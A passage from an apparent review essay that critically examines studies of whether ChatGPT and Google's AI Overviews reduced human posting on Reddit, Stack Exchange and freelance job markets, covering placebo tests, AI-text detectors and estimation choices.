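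The five December placebo estimates allow a rough check on this, because they reflect whatever usually pushes the two groups apart, including economic news and fashions. Their standard deviation was 0.052. If the winter of ChatGPT's release was as variable as those five, the 95% interval for the release's effect would extend to a fall of about 11%. Five estimates can give only a rough guide, but they suggest that the study provides good evidence against a fall of 14% or more, and weaker evidence against the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn reported.

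### The choice of groups

The researchers fixed the groups in advance, so they could not move a community after seeing its numbers. They also explored the data from 40% of the communities and held back the other 60%. The estimate was −0.003 in the explored communities and +0.084 in the held-back ones, and neither differed significantly from zero, so exploring the data does not appear to have produced the result.

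Deciding which communities counted as hobbies still required judgement, and some of the 90 receive many questions that a chatbot can answer. People visit r/suggestmeabook to ask for recommendations, members of r/houseplants ask why leaves turn yellow, and members of r/3Dprinting ask why a print has warped. If ChatGPT took some of these questions too, the hobby group would also have declined, and comparing the two groups would understate any fall in the informational group.

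This spillover would have to be fairly large to matter. ChatGPT would have to have reduced posts in the average hobby community by about 5% for the confidence interval to include an 8.3% fall in the informational communities. That seems unlikely, because so many people post in hobby communities to show off what they have made. Ibrahim and Zaki could test for spillover by dropping the hobby communities with the most questions.

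A sharper test would compare communities within the informational group. In early 2023, ChatGPT could write a spreadsheet formula, but it could not look at a rash or listen to an engine, and it had little information from after 2021, such as current mortgage rates. If it displaced human help, r/excel should have lost more posts than r/AskDocs or r/RealEstate. Researchers have usefully compared programming languages on Stack Overflow in this way. With 26 communities the comparison would be imprecise, but it would not depend on the hobby communities.

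### Low adoption in the first six months

ChatGPT was new in the months the study covers, and many people who ask for advice on Reddit had probably never used it. Suppose one member in five had started using ChatGPT by spring 2023 and asked it a sixth of the questions they would otherwise have posted. Posts would fall by just over 3%, which is too small a drop for the study to detect, even though each of those users would have replaced a good deal of human help with AI help.

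Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% within six months. The Reddit result therefore shows that people seeking legal, medical or financial advice did not leave nearly as quickly as programmers did.

### The rise in 2024 and 2025

Ibrahim and Zaki checked for a later decline by comparing January 2021 to November 2022 with January 2024 to November 2025, leaving out 2023. Posts in the informational communities rose 24% (0.218 log points) relative to those in the hobby communities (p = 0.04).

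They do not attribute this rise to ChatGPT. Google's licensing deal with Reddit and its AI summaries date from the first half of 2024, and both may have changed how many people reached Reddit through search. Some of the later posts were also machine-written, though a check with AI-text detectors suggests that these can explain only a small part of the rise. The same comparison three years earlier, used as a placebo, gave +0.092, so informational communities had already been gaining on hobby communities over gaps this long. Subtracting the placebo result leaves a rise of 13%, but a single placebo is not enough to calculate a margin of error.

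Ibrahim and Zaki argue that the figures nevertheless make a large hidden decline unlikely. If AI had cut posts by 8.3%, other causes would have had to raise them by about a third to produce the observed 24% rise. But that 24% includes the earlier drift. Subtracting the drift leaves a 13% rise, so other causes would have had to raise posts by only about a quarter. That is still a large increase, but it is possible if Google was sending far more people to advice threads than to hobby ones.

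The timing within the two years is more worrying. The informational communities' lead over the hobby communities peaked at 0.36 log points in early 2024, then drifted back towards zero through 2025. If the whole lead disappeared, informational communities lost about 30% of their posts relative to hobby communities in less than two years, while chatbots were improving quickly and gaining users. The extra visitors from search may have stopped coming, but late displacement would produce the same pattern, and a 23-month average cannot reveal it. Ibrahim and Zaki's statement that no decline emerges once adoption reaches scale is therefore stronger than their data allow. Monthly estimates up to late 2026 would help distinguish the two explanations, particularly if the lead has turned into a deficit.

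### The mathematics sites as an earlier comparison

Ibrahim and Zaki write that no previous study had compared affected communities over the same months with similar ones that AI could not easily replace. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had done this two years earlier with their two mathematics sites, and their result held when they used those sites as the only comparison. Ibrahim and Zaki nevertheless cite the paper, inaccurately, as a before-and-after comparison within the affected population.

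The narrower claim that Ibrahim and Zaki's study is the best controlled of those on Reddit is reasonable. It compares 26 affected communities with 90 others on one platform, whereas the Stack Overflow comparison had a single affected site. No single community therefore has much effect on the result, and the researchers can measure ordinary variation directly. Gao and Hahn and Koonchanok had no such comparison group. These advantages are not a reason to discard the Stack Overflow estimates.

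### Do the two platforms contradict each other?

The gap between Reddit and Stack Overflow is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Ibrahim and Zaki compare their result with a 25% fall on Stack Overflow, but that figure is for late April 2023 and includes answers as well as questions. Their own figure is an average over six months and leaves out replies, which Reddit records as comments. The closest equivalent on Stack Overflow is the average fall in questions, which was 10%, with an interval from a fall of 20% to a rise of 1%. This overlaps with the interval for Reddit, but judging from these two estimates alone, the difference between the platforms is only just statistically significant.

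Later data show much more clearly that Stack Overflow and Reddit diverged. In 2025, Stack Overflow received 87% fewer questions than its earlier trend implied. Relative to hobby communities, Reddit's informational communities received more posts over 2024 and 2025 than before ChatGPT. None of the problems with either study could explain a difference this large.

Ibrahim and Zaki suggest several reasons why people kept asking on Reddit. People may have stopped posting the easiest questions years earlier, as the curiosity communities suggest. A public post can also bring replies from people who have been in the same position, and others can find the answers later. AI may also help people work out what to ask, which could add some posts while it replaces others. The researchers cannot tell these explanations apart. If the last one is right, AI displaced some posts even though the total stayed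 steady.

Programmers can also run ChatGPT's code and see at once whether it works, but most people asking for advice have no such quick test. A tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit cannot test the answer without risking the money, so they have more reason to want a second opinion from someone who has been through it. This could explain why activity in Reddit's informational communities as a group did not fall as it did on Stack Overflow. It does not explain why Burtch and colleagues found no fall in Reddit's programming communities, whose members can run the code too.

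## Whether machine-written posts hide a fall in human posting

The number of posts in Reddit's advice communities can hold steady while fewer people ask for advice. Suppose a community received 1,000 posts a month in both 2022 and 2025, but AI produced 100 of each month's posts in 2025 and nobody was waiting for a reply to them. Requests from people would then have fallen by 10%.

Some machine-written posts are promotions rather than requests for help. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that companies promote their products on Reddit because AI search tools often draw on it. But a machine-written post can also come from someone who wants help. A tenant with little English might describe a dispute to ChatGPT and post the tidier version on r/legaladvice. That tenant is still asking other people for help, so subtracting every machine-written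 post would undercount the people who do.

### How much machine text would hide an 8.3% fall

Ibrahim and Zaki's estimate for informational communities has a 95% interval that begins at −0.034 log points. The 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn reported is −0.086. For the interval to include it, machine-written posts would have to account for the difference of 0.052. If they make up a share f of the total, then

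log(1 − f) = −0.052

and f is 5.1%. This is the extra share compared with hobby communities, because machine text that inflates both groups equally cancels out. For 8.3% to become the best estimate, rather than the edge of the interval, the extra share would have to be nearly 13%.

### The trouble with counting flagged posts

The obvious test is to run a detector over the posts and count those that score above a cutoff. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran this test on long comments in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. With a strict cutoff of 0.99, they found little machine-written text overall, but monthly peaks of 6.3% in r/askscience and 8.5% in r/teenagers. Lowering the cutoff to 0.95 doubled their overall estimate.

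They also found flagged comments in r/teenagers from before ChatGPT's release and attribute them to older text generators. The comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, so teenagers may well have written them. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) likewise flagged about 1.3% of Reddit posts from January to November 2022, when hardly any were machine-written.

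Detectors may also make more mistakes with some writers than with others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. Some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written. But if a detector wrongly flags some writers more often, counting every post above a cutoff score as machine-written would create a false difference between communities with different mixes of writers.

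### Comparing average scores

Ibrahim and Zaki avoided cutoffs by using the detector's score directly. Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, has a small language model read a post and work out how probable each word was, given the words before it. The score is

(Σ log p − Σ E[log p]) / √(Σ Var[log p])

where p is the probability of the word that actually came next, and the expected value and variance come from the model's own predictions. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so their text usually scores higher than people's.

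The researchers used the detector to score 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from two periods, January 2021 to November 2022 and January 2024 to November 2025. They averaged the scores for each community in each period and then calculated a difference-in-differences, as they had for the post counts. They did not label individual posts as human or machine-written. If the detector scores a community's members 0.2 too high in both periods, the subtraction removes that error. It would not fully remove the error if the membership changed, for example because search engines brought in more people writing in a second language.

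The average post score fell by 0.102 in informational communities and by 0.155 in hobby communities, so the informational average rose by 0.053 relative to the hobby average. To convert this into a share of posts, the researchers had four language models write text for the titles of 300 real posts from before ChatGPT. If a model's posts score S higher than human ones on average, replacing a share f of human posts with its text raises the average by f × S. The share of machine-written posts therefore rose by 0.053/S more in informational communities than in hobby communities.

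| Model used for calibration | Gap between its posts and human posts (S) | Extra machine share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.48 | 2.1% | 0.2% to 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.88 | 2.8% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.75 | 3.0% | 0.3% to 5.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.56 | 3.4% | 0.3% to 6.5% |

All four estimates of the machine share are below the 5.1% rise in posts, but three of their intervals extend above it, so the test does not fully rule out a hidden fall of 8.3%. Such a fall would require the true change in posts to be near the bottom of its interval and the machine share to be near the top of its own. Subtracting the estimated machine share from the 5.1% rise leaves a rise of 1.5% to 3%.

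This subtraction uses post counts from the six months after ChatGPT's release but scores from 2024 and 2025. Ibrahim and Zaki expected machine text to be more common in the later period, which would make their test cautious. But La Cava and colleagues found the highest concentration in the months just after the release. That peak may be partly an artefact, since text from early models was probably easier to detect.

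Extra machine text would have to make up between a fifth and a quarter of posts in informational communities in 2024 and 2025 to hide an 8.3% fall in human posting. The test found far less than that. A smaller share would have been enough by late 2025, when those communities' lead had nearly gone.

### What the detector could miss

Scores fell in every group, although more machine text should have raised them. Something else must have changed how people wrote, and its effect on hobby communities was about three times the 0.053 that Ibrahim and Zaki attribute to AI. Their calculation is right only if this other change affected both groups equally. They tested their post counts at 66 placebo dates but report no placebo result for the scores. They could get one by comparing posts from 2017 and 2018 with those from 2021 and 2022.

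The detector also cannot reliably score text of fewer than 200 characters, and hobby communities have many such posts, often photographs with a caption. In the later period it could score about 75% of posts in informational communities but only 42% in hobby communities. Adjusting for the length of the scored posts barely changed the result, but that adjustment leaves out the posts that were too short to score.

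The missing short posts matter because the counts include them. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the longer posts in informational communities, 7% of those in hobby communities and none of the short posts in either. The extra share among longer posts would be 3 percentage points, in line with the study. Among all posts, AI would have written 7.5% in informational communities and 2.9% in hobby communities, an extra share of 4.6 points. If the shares among longer posts were 4% and 1%, the extra share among all posts would be only 2.6 points. Whether the true figure is close to 5.1% therefore depends on the total amount of machine text, which this method cannot measure.

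AI probably wrote few of the short posts. Pangram, which sells an AI detector, analysed what users of its browser extension saw between April and June 2026. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, Pangram classified 3% of Reddit texts of 50 to 250 words as fully machine-written, and 13% of longer ones. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept only posts of at least 500 characters, their estimated extra share rose to between 3.5% and 5.6%.

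Machine text that people have edited would also score closer to human writing. If machine text scores less than 1.04 above human posts, the estimate would rise past 5.1%. A spammer might edit text to avoid detection, but much edited text probably comes from people like the tenant, whose posts don't hide a loss of human help-seeking. The researchers also left out the text of posts that moderators had removed. If moderators were removing machine-written posts and the monthly counts still included them, the scores would understate the machine-written share of those counts.

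### Who writes the replies

Ibrahim and Zaki found no sign in Reddit comments that machines had taken over the answers while people kept asking the questions. Fast-DetectGPT reliably detected only GPT-4o's comments. Calibrated on those, it showed the machine-written share falling by 5.7 percentage points in informational communities relative to hobby communities. A second detector, Binoculars, could also detect Claude Sonnet 4's comments. Calibrated on either model, it showed a relative fall of less than 1 point, and the intervals exclude a rise of more than about 4 points.

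Neither detector could reliably distinguish comments by DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2 from human ones. Fast-DetectGPT rated a GLM-5.2 comment as more likely to be machine-written than a human one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comments from such models could have become much more common without affecting the result.

According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, Pangram's newer detector classified 98.1% of Reddit replies as human-written, but 11.6% of top-level posts as machine-written. These figures cover only texts of at least 50 words that people who had installed the extension happened to see, and they rely on Pangram's own estimate that its detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000. Even so, they suggest that the replies people receive on Reddit still come mostly from other people.

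### The vocabulary of Stack Exchange answers

Researchers can also look for words that chatbots overuse. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) uses 56 such words, including "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore", taken from earlier research. The study covers 3.8 million answers posted on 170 Stack Exchange sites between January 2019 and March 2024. It leaves out Stack Overflow because that site would have dominated the results.

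From the second quarter of 2023, the words appeared in about 14% more answers than expected from their earlier trend. To check whether word use was changing in general, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common. The largest rise for any list was about 7%.

Before ChatGPT, only 5.6% of answers contained any of these words, so a 14% rise would add less than one answer in a hundred. If half of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one of the words, AI would need to have written just under 2% of all answers, not 14%, to produce the rise. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) used a detector with a cutoff and flagged 3.6% of 230,000 Stack Exchange answers from the first four months after ChatGPT's release.

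The telltale words rose by about 29%, relative to the ordinary words, on the least edited third of sites and did not change on the most edited third. Liu ranked the sites by how many answers from before the release had been edited within 30 days of posting. The pattern also appeared among answers that nobody had edited, so editors deleting the telltale words cannot fully explain it. It depended mainly on how often authors revised their own answers. Authors who did so often may have had less use for a chatbot, but Liu had no data on who used one. Liu had planned to test a different explanation, the amount of code on each site, and found the link with editing while comparing 15 site characteristics. The link held up in several checks, but other researchers should test it on another platform.

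On the least edited sites, the typical number of answers per month roughly halved. Machine text therefore seems to have grown most where activity was falling fastest, and it fell far short of offsetting the decline.

### When people pick up a chatbot's words

Some of the new vocabulary may have come from people writing without AI. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in text. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above a synthetic control made from other words, then fell back once the word became known as a sign of AI. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also reports that words overused by AI became more common in unscripted speech.

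Yakura and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used the word it had used 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time.

Vocabulary alone therefore cannot show whether a person wrote an answer. The timing on Stack Exchange fits pasted text somewhat better than a change in people's own word choice, because use of the words rose to a new level within about six months of ChatGPT's release and stayed there. In the podcasts, by contrast, "delve" did not peak until mid-2024. But some of the Stack Exchange rise came from people who posted regularly both before and after the release, so that part is not evidence that machines replaced them.

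Ma and colleagues list 18 Stack Exchange sites that had banned AI-written text by April 2023, a list Liu did not have. After the bans, flagged answers became rarer on those sites, and questions rose by about 14% relative to similar sites without a ban. However, Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and Zheng that found questions fell in communities dominated by Stack Overflow. People may ask more when they expect a person to answer, but the first bans came so soon after ChatGPT's release that there is little earlier data to compare. Checking whether the words Liu tracked rose less on the 18 sites would help show how much of the new vocabulary was pasted text.

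### What a post count measures after 2023

Machine-written posts raise the total count, so they cannot explain the fall in questions on Stack Overflow. If some of the remaining questions are machine-written, human posting has fallen by even more than the count suggests. A steady count could also hide a fall in human posting. If Pangram's 11.6% share of machine-written posts applied to a community whose total had not changed since 2022, people could be writing almost 12% fewer posts there.

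Comparing advice communities with hobby communities corrects only for the share of machine-written posts that both have in common. If AI wrote a tenth of the posts in both, Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison would be correct, but the raw counts would overstate human writing in both. Estimating the total share of machine-written posts requires correcting for the detector's mistakes. For example, if a detector flags 5% of posts, wrongly flags 1.3% of human ones and catches 80% of machine ones, the true share is (5 − 1.3)/(80 − 1.3), or 4.7%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a more elaborate version of this correction and estimated that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for Reddit's advice communities.

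Even an exact count of machine-written posts would not show how many people were still seeking help from others, because it would include both spam and posts by people who used AI to describe a real problem, such as a tenant asking for advice. Researchers could get a better estimate by checking whether the person who posted a question came back to reply to the answers, as someone with a real problem often does.

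## Google's AI summaries and Reddit discussion

Many people reach Reddit through Google. They search for a problem, find a thread where someone else described it, and sometimes join in. In May 2024, Google began showing American users AI Overviews, which are short AI-written answers with links to their sources, usually above the ordinary results. Someone satisfied with the summary has no need to open the thread. But a summary that cites a Reddit discussion may lead people to a community they had never heard of.

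*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) estimated that AI Overviews increased daily comments in Reddit's general-audience communities by 12.0%.

### Communities that AI Overviews cannot cite

The study relies on a Google policy that allows adult communities in ordinary search results but bars AI Overviews from citing them. The researchers therefore compared 70,683 general-audience communities with 34,329 adult ones, defined as those where more than half of the posts in December 2023 carried an "over 18" flag. They counted each community's daily comments from January 2024 to July 2025. Their "after" period starts on 15 August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries, including the United Kingdom, India and Brazil.

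To check whether Google follows its policy, the researchers typed 1,000 Reddit post titles into the search engine by hand in April 2026. The 500 titles from adult communities produced 190 summaries, none of which cited adult content. This is good evidence that Google follows the policy, though the check took place eight months after the study period and covered only popular communities.

The check also points to a possible spillover. Google showed a summary for 38% of the adult titles, so AI Overviews could have drawn readers away from adult communities without sending any to them. If the summaries reduced comments by a tenth in every community, and citations then made up the loss in general-audience communities, only adult communities would end up with fewer comments. They averaged about 32 comments a day beforehand, so they would lose about 3. The comparison would then show a gain of about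 3 comments a day in general-audience communities, even though their comment counts had not changed.

### More comments, but no detectable change in new posts

The table shows the average number of comments per community per day.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-audience communities | 105.36 | 114.54 | +9.18 |
| Adult communities | 32.27 | 28.83 | −3.44 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +12.62 |

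The estimate of 12.62 extra comments a day is 12.0% of the general-audience communities' earlier average. More than a quarter of the estimate comes from an 11% fall in comments in adult communities, although Zhang and colleagues describe activity there as roughly flat.

Unlike most studies of ChatGPT's release, this one uses plain counts instead of logarithms, so it assumes that without AI Overviews both groups would have gained or lost the same number of comments, even though one group started with three times as many. If we assume the same percentage change instead, the averages in the table imply a relative rise of 22%. Both assumptions give a rise, but its size depends heavily on which one is used.

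The number of people commenting each day rose by 12.4%, almost exactly as much as the number of comments. The researchers conclude that more people joined in, rather than the same people writing more. However, they counted commenters separately for each day, so a regular member who began commenting on five days a week instead of four would also raise the figure.

They found no clear change in the number of new posts or the number of people writing them. They mention this only in a footnote, without figures, so a moderate rise or fall is possible.

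The result for posts matters more for displacement than the result for comments. In an advice community, a new post is usually a request for help and a comment is usually a reply. If comments rose by 12% and posts did not change, requests received more replies on average, but people did not ask for help more often. Many of the comments were probably not help, since the study covers communities of every kind, including news and sport.

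### When a summary advertises a discussion

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise with the economist Phillip Nelson's 1970 distinction between goods that buyers can judge before buying and goods they can judge only by using them. A summary can replace a visit when the reader wants a fact, such as the capital of France, but not when the reader wants a discussion of what living in Paris is like. In that case, the summary may attract readers to the discussion.

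To test this, the researchers had a Google language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the communities by name, title and description. It labeled a community fact-based if a reader could get most of its value from the posts alone, and experience-based if the comments were essential. AI Overviews added an estimated 17.6 comments a day in experience-based communities and 7.7 in fact-based ones, a ratio of 2.3.

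This ratio compares numbers of comments, not percentages, and we should expect more comments in communities that depend on them. If experience-based communities averaged 145 comments a day before AI Overviews and fact-based ones averaged 63, which is consistent with the overall average of 105, comments would have risen by 12% in both groups. The fact-based group is also a poor test of whether summaries replace factual discussion, because the model was told to put memes and image galleries in it. Comments rose in both groups, so the study did not find a kind of community that lost discussion overall.

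Citations may also not bring enough readers to cause such a rise. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an analysis of a panel's browsing records, found that people clicked a cited source on only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. If people arriving from Google wrote a quarter of Reddit's comments, their comments would have to increase by about half to raise the total by 12%. Links that so few people follow seem unlikely to produce that increase.

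### The arrival of AI Mode

In August 2025, Google launched AI Mode in most of the world. It lets users ask follow-up questions, so someone reading about life in Paris can ask about rents or schools without leaving Google. If people had been visiting Reddit for details that a short summary left out, AI Mode should have reduced those visits.

Zhang and colleagues extended their data to December 2025 and found that most of the gain disappeared. The effect on experience-based communities fell from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than 5, roughly the same as in fact-based communities. The experience-based communities' advantage in number of commenters fell by 59%. By November 2025, the monthly estimates for all general-audience communities were no longer distinguishable from zero.

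The timing only partly fits AI Mode as the cause. Americans could use it from May 2025, and they made up over 40% of Reddit's daily users that autumn, according to figures in The Desk (2025). Some of the decline should therefore have begun in May, but the monthly estimates held steady from April to July. Perhaps few Americans used AI Mode at first. The researchers also had no comparison group of countries without AI Mode, so something else could have reduced general discussion on Reddit that autumn.

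### Are adult communities a fair comparison?

Adult communities have the same software and owner as the rest of Reddit, but they may not grow at the same rate. Reddit's default front page for logged-out visitors leaves them out, so newcomers mostly see general-audience communities. Reddit's daily users jumped 50% in the second quarter of 2024, according to The Desk. This growth could have increased comments in general-audience communities even without AI Overviews.

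The researchers looked for such a difference in data from January to April 2024, before the US launch, and found no significant difference between the two groups' trends in comments. But four months is a short time, and the 95% interval includes the possibility that daily comments in general-audience communities were rising by almost one more each month than in the other group. The midpoints of the before and after periods are about nine and a half months apart, so a drift at that rate would produce about 9 of the 12.6 extra comments. The test therefore cannot exclude a trend that explains most of the effect.

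Zhang and colleagues also asked how far the groups could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result lost statistical significance. The limit is 30% of the largest shift between the groups before August 2024 for comments, and 50% for commenters. The result would therefore lose significance if the groups had drifted apart by as much as that largest earlier shift, which is the benchmark Roth and colleagues describe. That benchmark may be too strict here, because AI Overviews could have caused some of the earlier shift by affecting American users.

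Google launched AI Overviews in the US on 14 May 2024, three months before the researchers' "after" period begins. Some of the "before" data therefore include the effect of AI Overviews, which would make the estimate too low. Moving the start of the "after" period to May gave a rise of 10.1% in comments and 10.5% in commenters.

General-audience communities were more active, relative to adult ones, in July 2024 than in May or June. The researchers attribute this to the US launch, but July also brought an assassination attempt on Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, which gave people more to discuss outside adult communities. The "after" period also included the election and the start of Trump's second term, and the estimated effect peaked in February 2025, shortly after the inauguration. Excluding that month reduced the rise only to 11.2%, but other months also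 had plenty of political news.

News is a less convincing explanation for the smaller communities. The researchers divided communities into four groups by number of subscribers. Comments rose by 10% in the group of largest communities but by 56% in the group with 239 to 2,080 subscribers. The researchers suggest that AI Overviews helped people find little-known communities. But small adult communities may have gone quiet sooner than other small communities, which would produce the same pattern.

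Google's licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 is another possible cause. The researchers ran placebo tests on the dates of the deal, a Google ranking update and Reddit's stock market flotation in March. They compared the 30 days before and after each event and found no significant change in comments. The margins of error exclude an immediate rise of more than about 2%. However, a ranking change could bring new members over many months, and a 30-day window would miss most of that.

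Laws requiring websites to check visitors' ages might have reduced activity in adult communities. More than twenty American states had passed such laws by July 2025, but they apply to sites where a large share of the content, typically more than a third, is sexual, and by one rough estimate only about 5% of Reddit posts are adult. Zhang and colleagues argue that the laws may even have sent people to Reddit when large pornography sites blocked whole states, which would make their estimate too low. Reddit began checking ages in the United Kingdom on 25 July 2025, too late to affect the main result. Those checks also cannot explain the decline after AI Mode, because fewer comments in adult communities would have made activity in the other communities look higher by comparison.

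### Fewer visits to Wikipedia and other websites

In the best-known contrary result, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) first estimated in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* that AI Overviews reduced page views of English Wikipedia articles by 15%. They compared 52,262 English articles with versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, whose main readers did not yet have the summaries.

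Zhang and colleagues contrast this estimate with their own, but it is out of date. A version of the paper revised in October 2026 puts the fall at 5.5% relative to German and 4.8% relative to French. It measures only visits from search engines and compares percentage changes.

The first version used raw view counts, and its reported averages suggest that this choice produced most of the 15% fall. Views of the English articles fell by 17%, from 1,458 to 1,216 a day. Views of the other language versions fell by 14%, but from an average of only 153, so the calculation subtracted just 21 views from the English loss of 242. Comparing percentages gives a relative fall of only about 4%. In the revised paper, comparing English with Japanese alone still gives a 17% fall, though that comparison covers a shorter period and a less similar readership.

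A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence that summaries reduce visits. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews from the results page and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of this group noticed no change or were unsure.

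When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 clicks per search among people whose summary was hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches without a summary. Since summaries appeared for about 42% of searches, clicks across all searches fell by about 19%. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the 38% drop at 39.8% and report that links inside the summaries attracted only about 8% of all clicks.

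A third group had to use AI Mode and clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 under ordinary Google. Many people in this group left the study or got around the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

Clicks can fall while comments rise, because most visitors to Reddit read without writing. Suppose a community has 1,000 visitors from Google a day, of whom 10 leave a comment. If AI Overviews answer the questions of 400 people who would only have read a thread, but bring in 20 newcomers, one of whom comments, visits fall by 38% and comments rise by 10%.

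AI can therefore send people towards human discussion as well as away from it. The evidence that it draws readers away is much stronger, because it comes from a randomized experiment, whereas the rise in comments could be due to Reddit's growth. Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded which websites participants visited, so their data could show whether summaries increased or reduced visits to Reddit. Linking those visits to comments would be harder but would test the advertising explanation directly.

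### Search as a rival explanation after 2023

About half of Reddit's traffic came from Google in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit*, so a change to Google's rankings can alter how many people find an advice community, regardless of what they think of chatbots. The Desk reports that ranking changes made Reddit less visible in 2025. This adds to the events of 2024 that already make it harder to interpret the rise in informational posts found by Ibrahim and Zaki.

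Even the effects of Google's own AI features are hard to separate from those of its search rankings. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google describes the sources its summaries cite as "top web results", so a Reddit thread that drops in the rankings may also lose its place in the summaries. If visits to the thread then fall, a researcher cannot tell which loss caused the decline.

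The same problem affects the latest figures. *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that weekly visits from search engines fell by an average of more than a million each week in October 2026. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, blamed Google's AI features. But *Reddit Continues To Decline* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Reddit was also appearing in the results for fewer and fewer searches. If Reddit published search visits for each community, researchers could check whether the communities that lost the most visitors also lost the most posts.

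Reddit's response will further complicate later studies. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the company planned to start testing in the last quarter of 2026 a version of the site that only logged-in users can read. Some people who would have read a thread and then asked a question may leave when they see the login page, while others may open an account and start posting. A change in the number of requests for help after testing begins could therefore come from the login requirement, even if AI use stayed the same.

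## Freelance markets after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow and Reddit records show how often people ask for help, but not what the help is worth to them. On a freelance market, a client posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the platform records who won the contract and how much they earned. Researchers can therefore measure displacement in money as well as in the number of requests.

AI should be more tempting to someone hiring a translator than to someone asking a stranger for advice. An answer on Reddit is free, so a chatbot saves the person asking only time or embarrassment. A translator might charge $100 for a text that ChatGPT translates for free, which gives the client a reason to accept a slightly worse result. Most clients also care little about who does the translation, whereas someone who pays for counselling may be paying partly for the counsellor. Displacement also does more harm here,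 because a translator may lose income needed for rent, while a stranger on Reddit loses nothing when a question is never asked.

Contract records can also hide displacement. A freelancer may do the whole job with ChatGPT and charge the usual fee, which leaves the records unchanged. If competition then cuts the fee from $100 to $60, the number of contracts stays the same, but earnings fall by 40%.

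### Fewer posts for writing and translation

Clients posted fewer jobs in the kinds of work that ChatGPT does well. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) analyzed about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 and estimated that posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to "manual-intensive" work, such as video and audio services. The journal version gives the same figure for the first eight months after ChatGPT's release.

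Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided the work more finely, sorting over 3 million posts into 116 clusters by the skills clients asked for. They had GPT-4o label each cluster and changed the labels they disagreed with, which left 12 clusters that a language model could replace, 59 that it could complement and 45 that it did not affect.

Posts in the replaceable clusters fell by 25% relative to the unaffected ones. Posts fell by 59% for writing "About Us" pages, 52% for writing about real estate and 23% for translation between Western European languages. The decline was concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. The complementary clusters showed no clear change overall, but posts for machine learning grew by 24% and posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled.

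The labels are a possible weakness. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and its training data may have included news about which freelancers were losing work. If so, the model could have labelled some clusters replaceable based on those reported losses.

In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided a platform's jobs into 1,082 submarkets. They counted 917 as exposed, using a published score of how closely each occupation matches what language models can do. From September 2021 to August 2023, posts in the exposed submarkets fell by 0.221 log points, or 20%, relative to the other 165.

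The total value of contracts fell by 0.315 log points. Liu and colleagues treated this as a 31.5% drop and estimated the platform's loss at about $10.3 million a year. The correct conversion is 27%, which reduces the estimated loss to about $8.3 million.

### Smaller falls in freelancers' own records

Studies that follow freelancers instead of posts report much smaller effects. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) uses the work histories of 92,547 people on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, proofreaders and copy-editors started 2% fewer jobs a month than people in other occupations and earned 5.2% less.

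The 2% figure is misleading. The average freelancer started a job only once every three months, so most monthly counts are zero, and zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually handle this by adding 1 to every count before taking logarithms, as Hui and colleagues appear to have done, but the result no longer corresponds to a percentage of jobs.

Suppose 50 of 100 freelancers start one job each in an ordinary month and the rest start none. If ten of the 50 then lose their jobs to ChatGPT, the number of jobs falls by 20%. But the average of log(1 + jobs) falls from 0.347 to 0.277, which a researcher would report as a fall of about 7%.

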